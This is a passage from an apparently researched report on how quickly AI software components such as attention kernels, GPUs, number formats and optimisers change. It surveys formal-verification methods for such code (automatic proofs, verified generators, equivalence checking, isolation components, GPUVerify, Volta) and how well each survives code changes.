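DeepSeek's two reports also show that keeping a component in one release is weak evidence that the next will keep it. V4 kept V3's module for predicting several tokens at once "without modification" because it had worked well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) left it out of the main training run and used a separately trained module to draft tokens ahead of time.

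V4.1-Flash also changed the function the model computes to make the code more efficient. In V4, each block computes mixing weights *A* from the residual streams and then uses them to form its own input, so the GPU has to read the streams again once the weights are ready. In V4.1-Flash, each block uses the weights from the previous block instead, so one GPU kernel can do everything in a single pass, with half the memory traffic of the original implementation. DeepSeek found the loss of quality negligible.

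The serving software for V4.1-Flash departs from the model's definition. When a user resumes a long conversation, rebuilding the sliding-window cache exactly would require reprocessing one window of tokens for every layer. DeepSeek reprocesses a single window in total and accepts an approximate cache. The exact specification that Donaldson proposes for inference software would rule out this optimisation. To allow it, somebody would have to specify how much approximation is acceptable.

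None of these records cover the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies that publish little about their models' designs. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, but outsiders cannot tell how closely those resemble the closed ones. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* also covers only the text part of each model and leaves out many training details. The replacement rate inside the leading laboratories could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table. The laboratories' own engineers know the actual rate, and they would have to decide what to verify.

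### Are architectures converging or diversifying?

In an article comparing recent models with GPT-2, Raschka asked whether designers were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". There is good evidence that they are. Grouped-query and latent attention account for 132 of the 138 models in his count, and only one model has no attention at all. Laboratories also copy each other. DeepSeek's sparse attention appears in 14 models, including ones from Tencent and Mistral, and Kimi Delta Attention has spread to the GLM, Ling and Solar families. In the blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach expects the transformer to become one component among several, but cites a survey that found no non-transformers among the top ten models on any major benchmark.

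But the same gallery shows models moving away from a common design during 2026. Of the 16 models dated January to March, eight used full attention in every layer. Of the 29 dated September to late November, only two did. The others combine full attention with sliding windows, recurrent layers or sparse selection, or don't use full attention at all. MiniMax, Qwen, StepFun and Meituan have each developed their own sparse attention. The gallery is not a random sample, but a fall from a half to about a fifteenth is too large for selection alone to explain. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten new architectures from January and February alone.

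Both claims are true because designers have converged on a common set of components (softmax attention, RMSNorm, routed experts, matrix multiplication) but increasingly differ in how they arrange them and which tokens each layer may use. A proof about one component could apply to dozens of models, while a proof about a complete arrangement might apply to a single model family for a few months.

### Four versions of FlashAttention

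FlashAttention still computes the 2017 attention formula, but its algorithm and code have gone through four main versions, mostly because the chips changed.

The 2022 version introduced the tiles and running totals described above. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it ran two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch code. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better between threads and roughly doubled the speed again on Nvidia's Ampere GPUs. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah and colleagues, 2024) sped it up another 1.5 to 2 times on the next generation, Hopper. Hopper chips can move data and multiply matrices at the same time, so the third version assigns some groups of threads to fetch data and others to compute. *Sim-FA* (2026) reports that the third version's programmers chose the tile sizes and the number of pipeline stages by measuring alternatives.

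*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) had to redesign the algorithm for Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each a list of 128 numbers, the two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³ operations, about 8.4 million. Each of Hopper's processing units performs 4,096 of these per clock cycle, so the multiplications take 2,048 cycles. Each of Blackwell's performs 8,192, which halves the time to 1,024 cycles. Softmax also needs 128² exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on both chips because each unit computes 16 per cycle. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the multiplications on Hopper but equally long on Blackwell, so a program written for Hopper's balance leaves much of Blackwell's capacity unused.

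Zadouri and colleagues therefore approximate some of the exponentials with a polynomial, which they compute on other circuits. With a degree-three polynomial, the largest relative error after rounding to 16 bits is 0.390%, compared with 0.389% for the dedicated hardware. They also skip the rescaling step when it is unnecessary. The resulting code runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, and reaches 71% of the chip's theoretical maximum. The balance has already shifted again, because Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials in the B300, a revised Blackwell chip.

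The code could not have carried over anyway. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains that FlashAttention-3 did not run on Blackwell because Nvidia had replaced Hopper's matrix-multiplication instruction with one that uses a new kind of memory. Even within Blackwell, attention code for the consumer chips cannot make full use of the data-centre chips, according to *MpFA* (2026).

Six months after the fourth version, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) beat it by an average of 7.3% on that version's own tests. For attention without a causal mask, the new method subtracts a fixed number instead of the largest score so far, which removes the correction by e⁻² in the example above. A proof built around the running maximum would need a new argument for this step, and would also have to show that the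 exponentials never overflow with the fixed number. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) had already adapted the fourth version to 4-bit numbers by then.

### Number formats and optimisers

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and let chips do more arithmetic per second. Models long stored most of their numbers in 16 bits. FlashAttention-3 supported 8 bits in 2024, and DeepSeek V4 used 4 bits for its expert weights in April 2026. Five months later, V4.1-Flash extended 4 bits to the main attention cache. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so small groups of numbers share a scale factor, and rival standards exist for doing this. DeepSeek chose MXFP4, which the widest range of hardware supports, for part of its attention calculation. It based the cache format on Nvidia's NVFP4 and dropped one of the scale factors.

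DeepSeek justified dropping it with what was essentially an informal proof. The cache holds normalised lists of 512 numbers, so no entry can exceed √512, or about 22.6, if the learned scaling weights are no larger than about 1. The simplified format can represent numbers up to 2,688. The bound combines a general argument with a fact about this one model's weights, much as Gross and colleagues did in their proofs, so somebody has to check the weights again after retraining.

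An optimiser is the rule that turns errors during training into changes to the weights. Adam, from 2014, and its variant AdamW were the usual choice for about a decade. Muon, from 2024, treats each update as a matrix and repeatedly applies a polynomial to it, so that the update has roughly equal strength in every direction. DeepSeek V4 adopted Muon for most weights and kept AdamW for the rest. V4.1-Flash then applied Muon separately to each attention head, as the GLM and Kimi developers also do, and replaced AdamW with a third optimiser for the tables of token vectors. A proof about the training stack would depend on the optimiser, but a proof about a running model does not, because optimisers work only during training.

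### Languages, frameworks and chips

Programmers have written GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, since 2007. Triton, a Python-based language that handles many hardware details automatically, dates to 2019, according to *CAKE* (2026). Several newer languages work on tiles of data, as Triton does, but give the programmer more control or convenience. DeepSeek V4 uses one called TileLang, FlashAttention-4 uses Nvidia's CuTe-DSL, and PyTorch's developers introduced Helion in 2025.

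PyTorch's FlexAttention feature suggests why no single language has won. It lets researchers describe a variant of attention in a few lines of Python, which it originally turned into Triton code. That code reached about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper when the feature came out, but only about 60% later, because FlashAttention-3 improved faster. The gap was much wider on Blackwell because PyTorch's developers could not express the necessary techniques in their Triton version. They now generate CuTe-DSL code that plugs into FlashAttention-4, which makes demanding workloads 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast. Researchers still write the same few lines of Python, so a specification attached to that interface would still apply even though the code underneath has changed.

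New minor versions of the PyTorch framework have appeared every three or four months, from 2.0 in March 2023 to 2.10, which Nvidia researchers were using by March 2026. Not all of them change the parts a proof would cover. Nvidia has announced a new data-centre generation about every two years, with Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and revised chips such as the B300 in between. The FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 papers each appeared about two years after Nvidia announced the chips their code was written for. Experts needed much of a hardware generation to write and publish the fast code, before anyone could have tried to prove it correct.

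### Does AI-written code speed up the churn?

In *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026), Nvidia researchers had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 improve an attention kernel. The agent could read manuals and existing code, including FlashAttention-4, and run its attempts on a B200 GPU. In seven days without human help, it tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions, about one every four hours. The best was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 3.5% faster than a recent version of cuDNN, each of which had taken experts months. The agent took another 30 minutes to adapt it to grouped-query attention.

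A laboratory would have little reason to deploy every such version, because most of the 40 were steps towards the last one and it could wait for the search to finish. If it did deploy them all, it would have to redo any proof about the code several times a day. All 40 versions were meant to compute the same function, and the agent discarded any attempt that failed a numerical comparison with a reference on particular inputs. A machine-checked equivalence proof could replace that test if it were fast enough to keep up with the agent.

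Small gains may still be worth deploying at this scale. Dubach reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, sped up one of Gemini's kernels by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. On a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, saving 1% would pay for a lot of engineering.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing gives a broader measure. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) puts the share of Claude's code written by Claude at 90%. Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models help to build their successors, and notes that Anthropic expects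 to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

A 45-fold rise in code does not mean that every component changes 45 times as often, because much of the new code could be tests, internal tools and experiments that nobody would verify, and the figure does not separate additions from replacements. Anthropic also had an incentive to report a high figure, since it sells coding models and wanted to impress investors. But the number of available expert hours used to limit how often components were rewritten, and both the filing and the Nvidia experiment suggest that this limit is disappearing. It is disappearing fastest for GPU kernels, where a program can automatically measure whether a new version is better.

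### Approximate lifetimes

The table estimates how long each part lasts at the frontier before something newer replaces it. The estimates for the parts that change most slowly are based on general history, not on measurements of AI systems.

| Part | Approximate lifetime | Source or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest GPU kernel for one operation on one chip | Days to months | Chen and colleagues' agent produced 40 versions in a week; Stashuk and colleagues overtook FlashAttention-4 in six months |
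| Framework release | 3 to 4 months | PyTorch went from 2.0 to 2.10 in three years |
| Attention design in one model family | 10 weeks to 6 months or more | Release dates in Raschka's gallery |
| Algorithm for computing attention | 1 to 2 years | FlashAttention versions from 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 |
| GPU generation and its matrix instructions | About 2 years | Nvidia's announcements; Blackwell dropped Hopper's instruction |
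| Number format for weights and caches | About 2 years | 8-bit attention in 2024, 4-bit weights and caches in 2026 |
| Kernel language | 5 years or more, but less for the fastest code | Triton dates from 2019, but PyTorch needed another language for Blackwell |
| Optimiser | About 10 years for Adam, months for details of Muon | DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1-Flash reports |
| Outline of the transformer block | 9 years so far | Nearly every model in Raschka's gallery has it |
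| Hypervisor | Several years for the design | It must keep running customers' existing systems; seL4's proof has survived changes since 2009 |
| CPU instruction set | Decades | 64-bit x86 dates from 2003, and chipmakers keep old instructions |
| Floating-point standard (IEEE 754) | Decades | It dates from 1985; the 4-bit formats lie outside it |
| Matrix multiplication | Permanent | Its definition is fixed; only the number format and the code change |

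Parts often stay in use long after newer ones outperform them. Data centres run GPUs for years, and a company may serve an older model until its customers have moved to a newer one. PyTorch still maintains its Triton attention code because it runs on a much wider range of hardware than the faster replacement. This long use extends the useful life of a proof, but it also leaves several versions in use at once, and each needs its own proof unless one proof covers several.

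## Which kinds of proof survive a change in the code?

Engineers who verify AI software have little control over how often a laboratory rewrites it, but they can choose how to build the proof, and that choice largely determines *f*, the fraction of the proof that a change destroys. They can write a proof about one program by hand, let software redo the proof after every edit, or verify a program that generates the code. They can also check each new version against a simple reference, or verify only a small component that limits what the rest of the system can do.

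### Repairing a hand-written proof

A hand-written proof follows the structure of one program. When the program changes, the proof checker rejects the steps that no longer work, and an engineer fixes them one at a time. The seL4 team worked this way, and its repairs took from days to more than a year of one person's time. Researchers in proof repair try to automate these fixes.

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) shows how a proof can break when nothing important has changed. In the Rocq proof assistant, a list is either empty or an element placed in front of another list. Rocq's standard library has a proof that joining two lists and reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. If somebody swaps the two cases in the definition of a list, the lists stay the same, but the proof fails because its steps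 handle the cases in the old order. The proof's six lines can go in 720 different orders, and even the right order would need further edits.

Their tool, Pumpkin Pi, therefore translates the complete low-level argument that Rocq compiles from the proof's text, rather than editing the text directly. It finds one function that converts old lists into new ones and another that converts them back, and proves that each undoes the other. It uses these functions to translate the argument, then turns the result back into text for engineers to maintain. A single command can repair the whole list library.

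Pumpkin Pi also handled larger changes, such as replacing unary numbers with binary ones. If a programmer switches from ordinary lists to lists of a fixed length, someone has to prove what the lengths are, and the tool does the rest. So the 1979 claim that a modified program is as hard to verify as a new one is wrong for at least this class of changes. But the class is narrow, because the old and new data types must be convertible into each other. Rewriting a GPU kernel mostly changes the order of operations and memory use, which this method does not address.

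### Rerunning the proof after every edit

Amazon's s2n program encrypts connections to many of the company's cloud services. Its developers change it constantly, so Amazon and Galois, a verification company, built proofs that a computer could redo without human help.

One of the proofs covers HMAC, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message. The team specified HMAC in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. A tool called SAW runs the C code on symbols instead of numbers to derive a formula for its output. An SMT solver then looks for an input on which the formula and the specification give different results. If a developer replaces *x* + *x* with 2*x*, SAW derives a new formula, the solver finds no such input, and nobody has to edit the proof. An engineer usually has to edit the proof only when a function's arguments change, or when the data the function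 keeps between calls changes in a way that affects the result.

Amazon began running the proofs on every proposed edit in November 2016. By the time the team published its results in 2018, the proofs had run 956 times and engineers had updated them three times, always before code review ended. The HMAC proof took about three months to build and takes about ten minutes to rerun. Many of the edits didn't touch the verified code, so three updates in 956 runs makes the proofs look more robust than they were.

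The guarantee is also incomplete, because SAW unrolls every loop and so can only check inputs of a fixed size. The team checked all 108 combinations of six hash functions, three key lengths and six message lengths, but messages can be up to 16 kilobytes long. They partly closed this gap with a hand-written Rocq proof that processing a message in pieces gives the same result as processing it whole. Another hand-written proof shows that HMAC's output looks random to anyone without the key, if the underlying hash function is sound. Both proofs depend on the specification of HMAC, not on Amazon's code, and the official specification had changed only once since 2002. The team had therefore done the manual work on the part that hardly ever changes and left the code to the automatic tools.

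Maintaining the proofs became harder as they grew. In a talk called *Verification is Engineering* (2020), the engineers said their proofs had gone from covering about 200 lines of C to nearly 3,000, with "a huge increase in code change and proof maintenance cost". The burden was still moderate in AWS-LC, the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, counts around 16 proof fixes against 616 proposed code changes in 2023, or about one fix for every 38 changes. Every change has to pass all the proofs, and running them takes half an hour.

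Peng also reports that proofs make developers more willing to use aggressive optimisations that would otherwise be too risky, a benefit that maintenance figures leave out. When AWS-LC's developers switched to verified assembly code for multiplication on the elliptic curve Curve25519, a common operation, it became 98% faster on Amazon's own processors.

### Proofs that fail for no good reason

Solvers make automatic proofs easy to redo, but they can be unpredictable. An SMT solver searches a huge space of possible arguments and often has to choose its next step more or less arbitrarily. Reordering the facts or renaming a variable can change that choice, and the solver may then fail to find a proof that it found before.

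Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives an example of a fragile proof. Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write the specification beside the code and an SMT solver checks that the two agree. Version 3.13.1 could verify a short function that adds two fractions, but the 4.x versions could not. Even in the older version, adding an unused variable made the proof fail. The developers fixed this by splitting the proof into three small lemmas, each with only the facts it needed, so that the solver had fewer ways to go wrong.

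*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this problem is by making harmless changes to 17,043 solver queries from six verification projects. The changes were renaming symbols, reordering statements and changing the solver's random seed, with 60 variants for each kind of change. The newest version of the solver was unstable on 2.6% of the queries, meaning that it proved some variants but failed on others too often to count as reliable. In one project the share was 5.0%. Upgrading the solver often increased instability.

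Even at a rate of 2.6%, a project with 2,000 queries would have about 52 unstable ones. If an edit disturbed all of them and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 93%.

Amazon's engineers used Dafny to rewrite the software that decides which requests to AWS are allowed. According to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. Robin Salkeld had already said in a 2022 talk, *Proof, but at What Cost?*, that Amazon's Dafny team considered proof instability by far the biggest threat to the language's adoption.

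The engineers reduced the number of unstable conditions from 41 to 4 by standardising the machines that ran the proofs, blocking edits that made proofs much less stable, and rewriting the worst proofs in smaller steps. They made the automatic proofs reliable by writing much more of the argument by hand. Their string-processing module grew from 800 lines, including 300 of proof, to 1,200 lines, including 1,100 of proof. Researchers working on Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, went further and ported its formal model from Dafny to the proof assistant Lean, where engineers spell out more of each proof and the proofs depend less on a solver's choices.

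### Proving the generator

CompCert, one verified generator, translates any C program. Fiat Cryptography is narrower and faster. It generates arithmetic code for elliptic-curve cryptography, which browsers and servers have long used to agree on secret keys.

This arithmetic works on numbers of roughly 255 bits and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Processors handle 32 or 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces. The fastest way to split it depends on the prime and the processor, so experts used to write separate code for each combination.

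They relied on a few common tricks. Many of the primes are slightly smaller than a power of two, so a computer can find remainders without division. For example, 32 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. Since 100 = 3 × 32 + 4, the remainder of 100 is 3 + 4 = 7. The computer can read off the 3 and the 4 because they are the upper and lower digits of 100 in binary.

Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, wrote such tricks as general templates in Rocq, with the prime and the word size as parameters, and proved them correct for all parameters. Their compiler inserts particular numbers, removes the loops and works out how large each variable can get to choose its type. They proved each of these steps correct once. For a new prime or word size, a programmer reruns the compiler with the new parameters, so *f* is zero.

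The developers of BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, used this to generate a new 64-bit version of the Curve25519 code without consulting the researchers. Together with some hand-written code for lookup tables, it was more than twice as fast as the version it replaced. The slide deck *Fiat Cryptography* estimates that the generated code probably runs in over 95% of browsers' secure connections.

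A new kind of optimisation still needs a new proof. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) describes how the developers added support for a cryptographic chip's special instructions by proving new rewriting rules for the compiler. The amount of proof therefore grows with the number of different techniques, not the number of primes and processors.

The generator's main drawback is that its code runs more slowly than hand-written assembly. In one test of a common operation on P-256, another widely used curve, the best generated code took 1,143 processor cycles, while the assembly took about 550. BoringSSL kept the assembly as an option for servers that need the speed. The proof also covers only the C code, not its compilation. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because the GCC compiler had mistranslated it. The loss of speed matters more for AI. PyTorch's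 generated attention code was also much slower than FlashAttention-3, and few laboratories would accept such a slowdown in a large training run.

### Checking each version against a reference

Engineers can get some of the speed back by letting an unverified tool optimise the code and then checking the result. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a project that gave Fiat Cryptography's output to a superoptimiser, a program that searches for faster sequences of instructions. A verified equivalence checker then proved that the faster code computed the same function, so nobody had to trust the superoptimiser or understand how it found the faster code.

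After each change, the engineers rerun the checker. The reference and their proofs about it stay the same. Erbsen and colleagues also used their generated code as a reference for checking existing production code, and they say this is much more straightforward than proving that the production code matches the mathematical definition.

Equivalence checking works best when the two versions of the code are similar. If an optimiser has only reordered some instructions, the checker can match the intermediate values one by one. But if the optimiser has switched to a different algorithm, these values don't match, and someone may have to supply the mathematical fact that makes the two algorithms equivalent. Equivalence checkers that rely on SMT solvers can also fail unpredictably, as Dafny can.

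### Proving only what enforces the rule

Sometimes engineers can leave most of the software unproved. On Amazon's servers, the hypervisor has to keep each customer's virtual machines from reading other customers' data. AWS moved all access to customers' data into a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine, rather than verify the whole hypervisor.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that the engine controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor must use a small set of calls to reach them, so AWS can rewrite that code without repeating the isolation proof. A bug in that code might crash a customer's machine, but it should not reveal the customer's data.

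*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small component that took about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle to verify. The proofs show that the verified operations follow their specification, and that no virtual machine can read or alter another's private data through those operations. AWS planned for verification from the start and wrote the component in a restricted form of Rust that is easier to reason about. The proofs cover starting, running and stopping virtual machines, but not yet the management of some devices and interrupts. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS says it will maintain the proofs as it adds features, but the component is too new to have a maintenance record like seL4's.

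Klein and colleagues describe an experiment with seL4 that offers some evidence that the design works under attack. On an autonomous Boeing helicopter, seL4 separated the critical flight software from an unverified copy of Linux. Professional attackers got complete control of Linux but could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

This approach works only for rules that a gatekeeper can enforce. A small component can stop one user's data from reaching another, whatever GPU kernels the laboratory runs. But it cannot ensure that an attention kernel returns the right numbers, because it would have to compute them itself to check them.

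### Attention, block by block

For a GPU kernel that computes attention, the specification fits on one line:

softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each query. Each row of *QKᵀ*/√*d* contains one token's scores against the others, s₁ to sₙ. The output for that row is the weighted average given earlier, the sum of e^sⱼ·vⱼ divided by the sum of e^sⱼ.

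FlashAttention computes this average one block of tokens at a time, and a proof has to show that the result is the same as computing it all at once. The proof relies on the fact that subtracting any number *c* from every score leaves the output unchanged, because this multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−c), which cancels. Programmers normally use the largest score as *c*, since e⁸⁹ is already too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

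But a program that reads the row in blocks knows only the largest score so far. Call it *m*. The program also keeps a total *ℓ*, the sum of e^(sⱼ−m) over the tokens it has read, and a weighted sum *a*, the sum of e^(sⱼ−m)·vⱼ. When a new block arrives, the program sets *m′* to the larger of *m* and the block's largest score, and computes:

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′)·ℓ + the sum of e^(sⱼ−m′) over the new block

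a′ = e^(m−m′)·a + the sum of e^(sⱼ−m′)·vⱼ over the new block

Each old term in *ℓ* is e^(sⱼ−m). Multiplying it by e^(m−m′) gives e^(sⱼ−m′), the correct term for the new total. The same holds for *a*. So if the stored numbers are correct before a block, they are correct after it. The program computes the first block directly, so by induction the numbers are correct at the end of the row. Dividing *a* by *ℓ* then gives the output, with the final *m* as *c*.

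For example, take the scores 0, ln 2, ln 4 and 0, whose exponentials are 1, 2, 4 and 1, and the values 8, 4, 2 and 16. The formula gives (8 + 8 + 8 + 16)/8 = 5. In blocks of two, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | *m* | *ℓ* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read scores 0 and ln 2 | ln 2 | ½ + 1 = 1.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Find the new maximum and multiply by e^(ln 2 − ln 4) = ½ | ln 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Add scores ln 4 and 0 | ln 4 | 0.75 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 |

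The output is 10/2 = 5, as it should be.

The proof doesn't require *m* to be the largest score. Any number works, as long as the program rescales correctly when the number changes. An engineer who states the lemma in this general form can reuse it for FlashAttention-4, which skips some of the rescaling, and for the later method that subtracts a fixed number. However, the general lemma doesn't show that the exponentials stay within the computer's range, because it is about real numbers, where a program that subtracted nothing would be equally correct.

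### Moving attention to a new GPU

When programmers rewrite the code for a new GPU, the lemma can be reused because it holds for blocks of any size. A similar argument shows that separate groups of threads can process parts of a row and combine their results. Somebody still has to prove that the new code performs this calculation, and three other parts of the proof depend on the code's details.

Memory safety depends on the block size and the data layout. A row of 1,000 tokens in blocks of 128 leaves 104 tokens for the last block, and the code must not treat the 24 empty slots as data.

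Whether code is free of data races depends on how its threads cooperate. A proof for FlashAttention-3 has to show that no group of threads reads a block before it arrives or overwrites a block that another group is still reading. Blackwell's matrix instructions use a new kind of memory, so engineers would have to describe those instructions formally and then write a new argument about timing.

Bounds on rounding error depend on the order of operations and the number format. If a program adds 1,024 positive numbers one after another, the standard bound on the relative error is about 1,023 times the error of a single rounding. If it adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs and so on, the bound falls to about 10 times that error. A bound proved for one version is therefore not useful for the other.

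The part of a proof that survives a code change is probably the smaller share of the work. The algebra above takes half a page, while the arguments about memory and thousands of threads have to cover every line of the code.

### Changing the attention function

The lemma may still apply when the attention function changes. It covers sliding-window attention, which averages over fewer tokens, because it holds for a list of scores of any length. It also covers the averaging in sparse attention, but somebody has to specify how the model selects the tokens. Grouped-query attention changes which heads share keys and values, which doesn't affect the lemma once the program has computed the scores. Linear attention has no softmax, so engineers need a different lemma.

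The five designs would respond to the two kinds of change roughly as follows:

| Design | New GPU, same function | New attention function |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written proof | Keep the algebra and redo most of the argument about the code | Change the specification and redo every step that used the old function |
| Automatic proof | Rerun it, describe any new instructions and repair the steps where the solver fails | Write a new specification and new hints for the solver |
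| Verified generator | Prove the rules for the new instructions once, then regenerate all the code | Nothing, if the generator's input language can express the function; otherwise prove a new template |
| Equivalence checking | Add the new instructions to the checker and rerun it | Write a new reference and rerun the checker |
| Enforcing component | Redo the parts that control the new hardware | Nothing, but the proof never covered the function's results |

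A verified generator looks best for a laboratory that expects many variants of attention on each chip, provided the generator can produce fast enough code. Equivalence checking suits a laboratory whose AI agents keep producing faster versions of the same function. The case for the Nitro Isolation Engine's approach is strongest when model designs change quickly, but only for properties such as isolation.

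### When the specification itself goes out of use

None of these designs helps if people stop needing the function. Cryptography seemed safe from this because its standards change slowly. Curve25519 dates from 2006, and P-256 is older.

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, including both of these curves. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist such attacks. The US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum algorithms, and browsers and cloud providers have begun to do so.

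The switch to post-quantum cryptography will eventually retire much of the code that Fiat Cryptography generates. The proofs will still be valid, but they only show that the code does its arithmetic correctly, not that attackers can't solve the underlying mathematical problem. The templates won't transfer easily, because Fiat Cryptography splits 255-bit numbers into pieces, while the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys uses remainders modulo 3,329, which fit in 12 bits and don't need splitting.

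The verified code has still been useful for years. Chrome has used the generated code since early 2018 and now combines Curve25519 with a post-quantum method, so the code will stay in use until browsers and servers drop Curve25519. Amazon's HMAC proofs should last longer, because the post-quantum standards replace the methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages, and connections will still need something like HMAC. Amazon's verified code also included some post-quantum algorithms by 2020, four years before NIST published its first post-quantum standards.

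## What AI software has been verified so far, and how tied is each result to one version?

Researchers have proved properties of many GPU kernels, compiler rules and plans for distributed training, mostly since 2025, but nobody has verified a complete training stack or serving system. In the process, they have found bugs in widely used code. Some of their proofs hold for tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) of every size, while others hold only for one compiled program at one size.

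### GPUVerify and kernels with barriers

GPUVerify proves that a GPU kernel has no data races. Donaldson and his colleagues started the project in 2011, when nearly all GPU kernels coordinated their threads only with barriers. A barrier is an instruction at which each thread waits until every thread in its block has arrived. Between two barriers, no thread in a race-free kernel reads or writes data that another thread is changing, so the order in which the threads run doesn't matter. GPUVerify therefore analyses a single order, which turns the parallel kernel into a sequential program.

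That program would still contain the work of thousands of threads. But a race is always a conflict between two threads, so GPUVerify keeps only two, whose numbers, *s* and *t*, are unknown but different. It assumes that the others could have written anything to shared memory.

For example, suppose each thread *t* writes to slot *t* of a shared array and then reads slot *t* + 1. A race occurs if another thread *s* writes the slot that *t* reads, which requires *s* = *t* + 1. An SMT solver immediately finds an example, *s* = 1 and *t* = 0. If the programmer puts a barrier between the write and the read, two threads can conflict only by writing the same slot before the barrier. That requires *s* = *t*, which is impossible for any two different threads, however many the GPU runs.

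The team tried GPUVerify on every public GPU benchmark suite it could get and found several real races. Rightware, a Finnish benchmarking company, ran GPUVerify on its own suite and found a defect. Engineers can rerun the tool after an edit without repairing a proof by hand, and the check doesn't depend on what function the kernel computes. But verifying a kernel with loops often requires extra facts about which memory each thread uses. If GPUVerify fails to infer them, it reports a possible race that looks just like a real one. The tool's speed also depended heavily on the solver, and an optimisation that simplified the program could make some kernels much slower to verify.

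Fast kernels for Nvidia's recent chips coordinate their threads differently. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) explains that on Hopper and Blackwell, one thread can request a copy of a whole tile of data, and a separate hardware unit makes the copy while the thread does other work. A counter in shared memory tracks which threads have arrived and which copies are unfinished. Threads that need the tile keep checking the counter until the data is there.

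GPUVerify's simplifications don't suit such a kernel. The threads need not all stop at the same point, so the kernel no longer divides into phases within which the order of execution doesn't matter. A hardware unit writes the tile, not one of the two threads. Whether a read is safe depends on a counter that many threads update, and the tool would have to assume that the counter could hold any value.

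Some newer tools have the same limited aim of ruling out unsafe behaviour. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) describes a preview feature of cuda-oxide, a compiler for GPU kernels written in Rust. While compiling a kernel, the feature proves in Lean that threads stay inside their arrays, don't race and all reach each barrier. It doesn't prove that the kernel computes the right result, so a kernel that subtracts where it should add can still pass. Pasham warns that the preview probably has soundness gaps.

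### Comparing a fast kernel with a simple one

Equivalence checkers go further and prove that a kernel's results are right. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, which runs a fast kernel and a slow, simple one on symbols, as SAW does with C code. For each output, Volta gets a formula from each kernel and then has to show that the two are equal.

For attention, much of this requires deciding whether a sum p₁e^h₁ + … + pₘe^hₘ is zero for every input, where each *p* and *h* is a polynomial. The researchers proved that a program can always decide this by collecting the terms with the same exponent and checking whether their coefficients cancel. In *x*·e^*y* + e^*y* − (*x* + 1)·e^*y*, for example, the coefficient of e^*y* is *x* + 1 − (*x* + 1), so the sum is always zero. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, could handle the attention kernels only when the two formulas had already become identical.

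Volta proved versions of FlashAttention and FlashAttention-2 equivalent to plain attention in under three minutes each, for 16 queries and 512 keys. It also verified a convolution kernel, written by a language model, that ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. Each proof treats floating-point numbers as real numbers and covers only the sizes in that run. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

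It rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial on adding up numbers. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads running in step, which Nvidia later stopped guaranteeing. This change in the platform made the code incorrect without anyone editing it.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes Dirigo, which picks one position in a program's output and checks it for all possible inputs. Dirigo found bugs in 600 of 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed the tests of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU kernels. Many of the programs are near-copies of each other, but the buggy ones still came from 68 of the 100 tasks.

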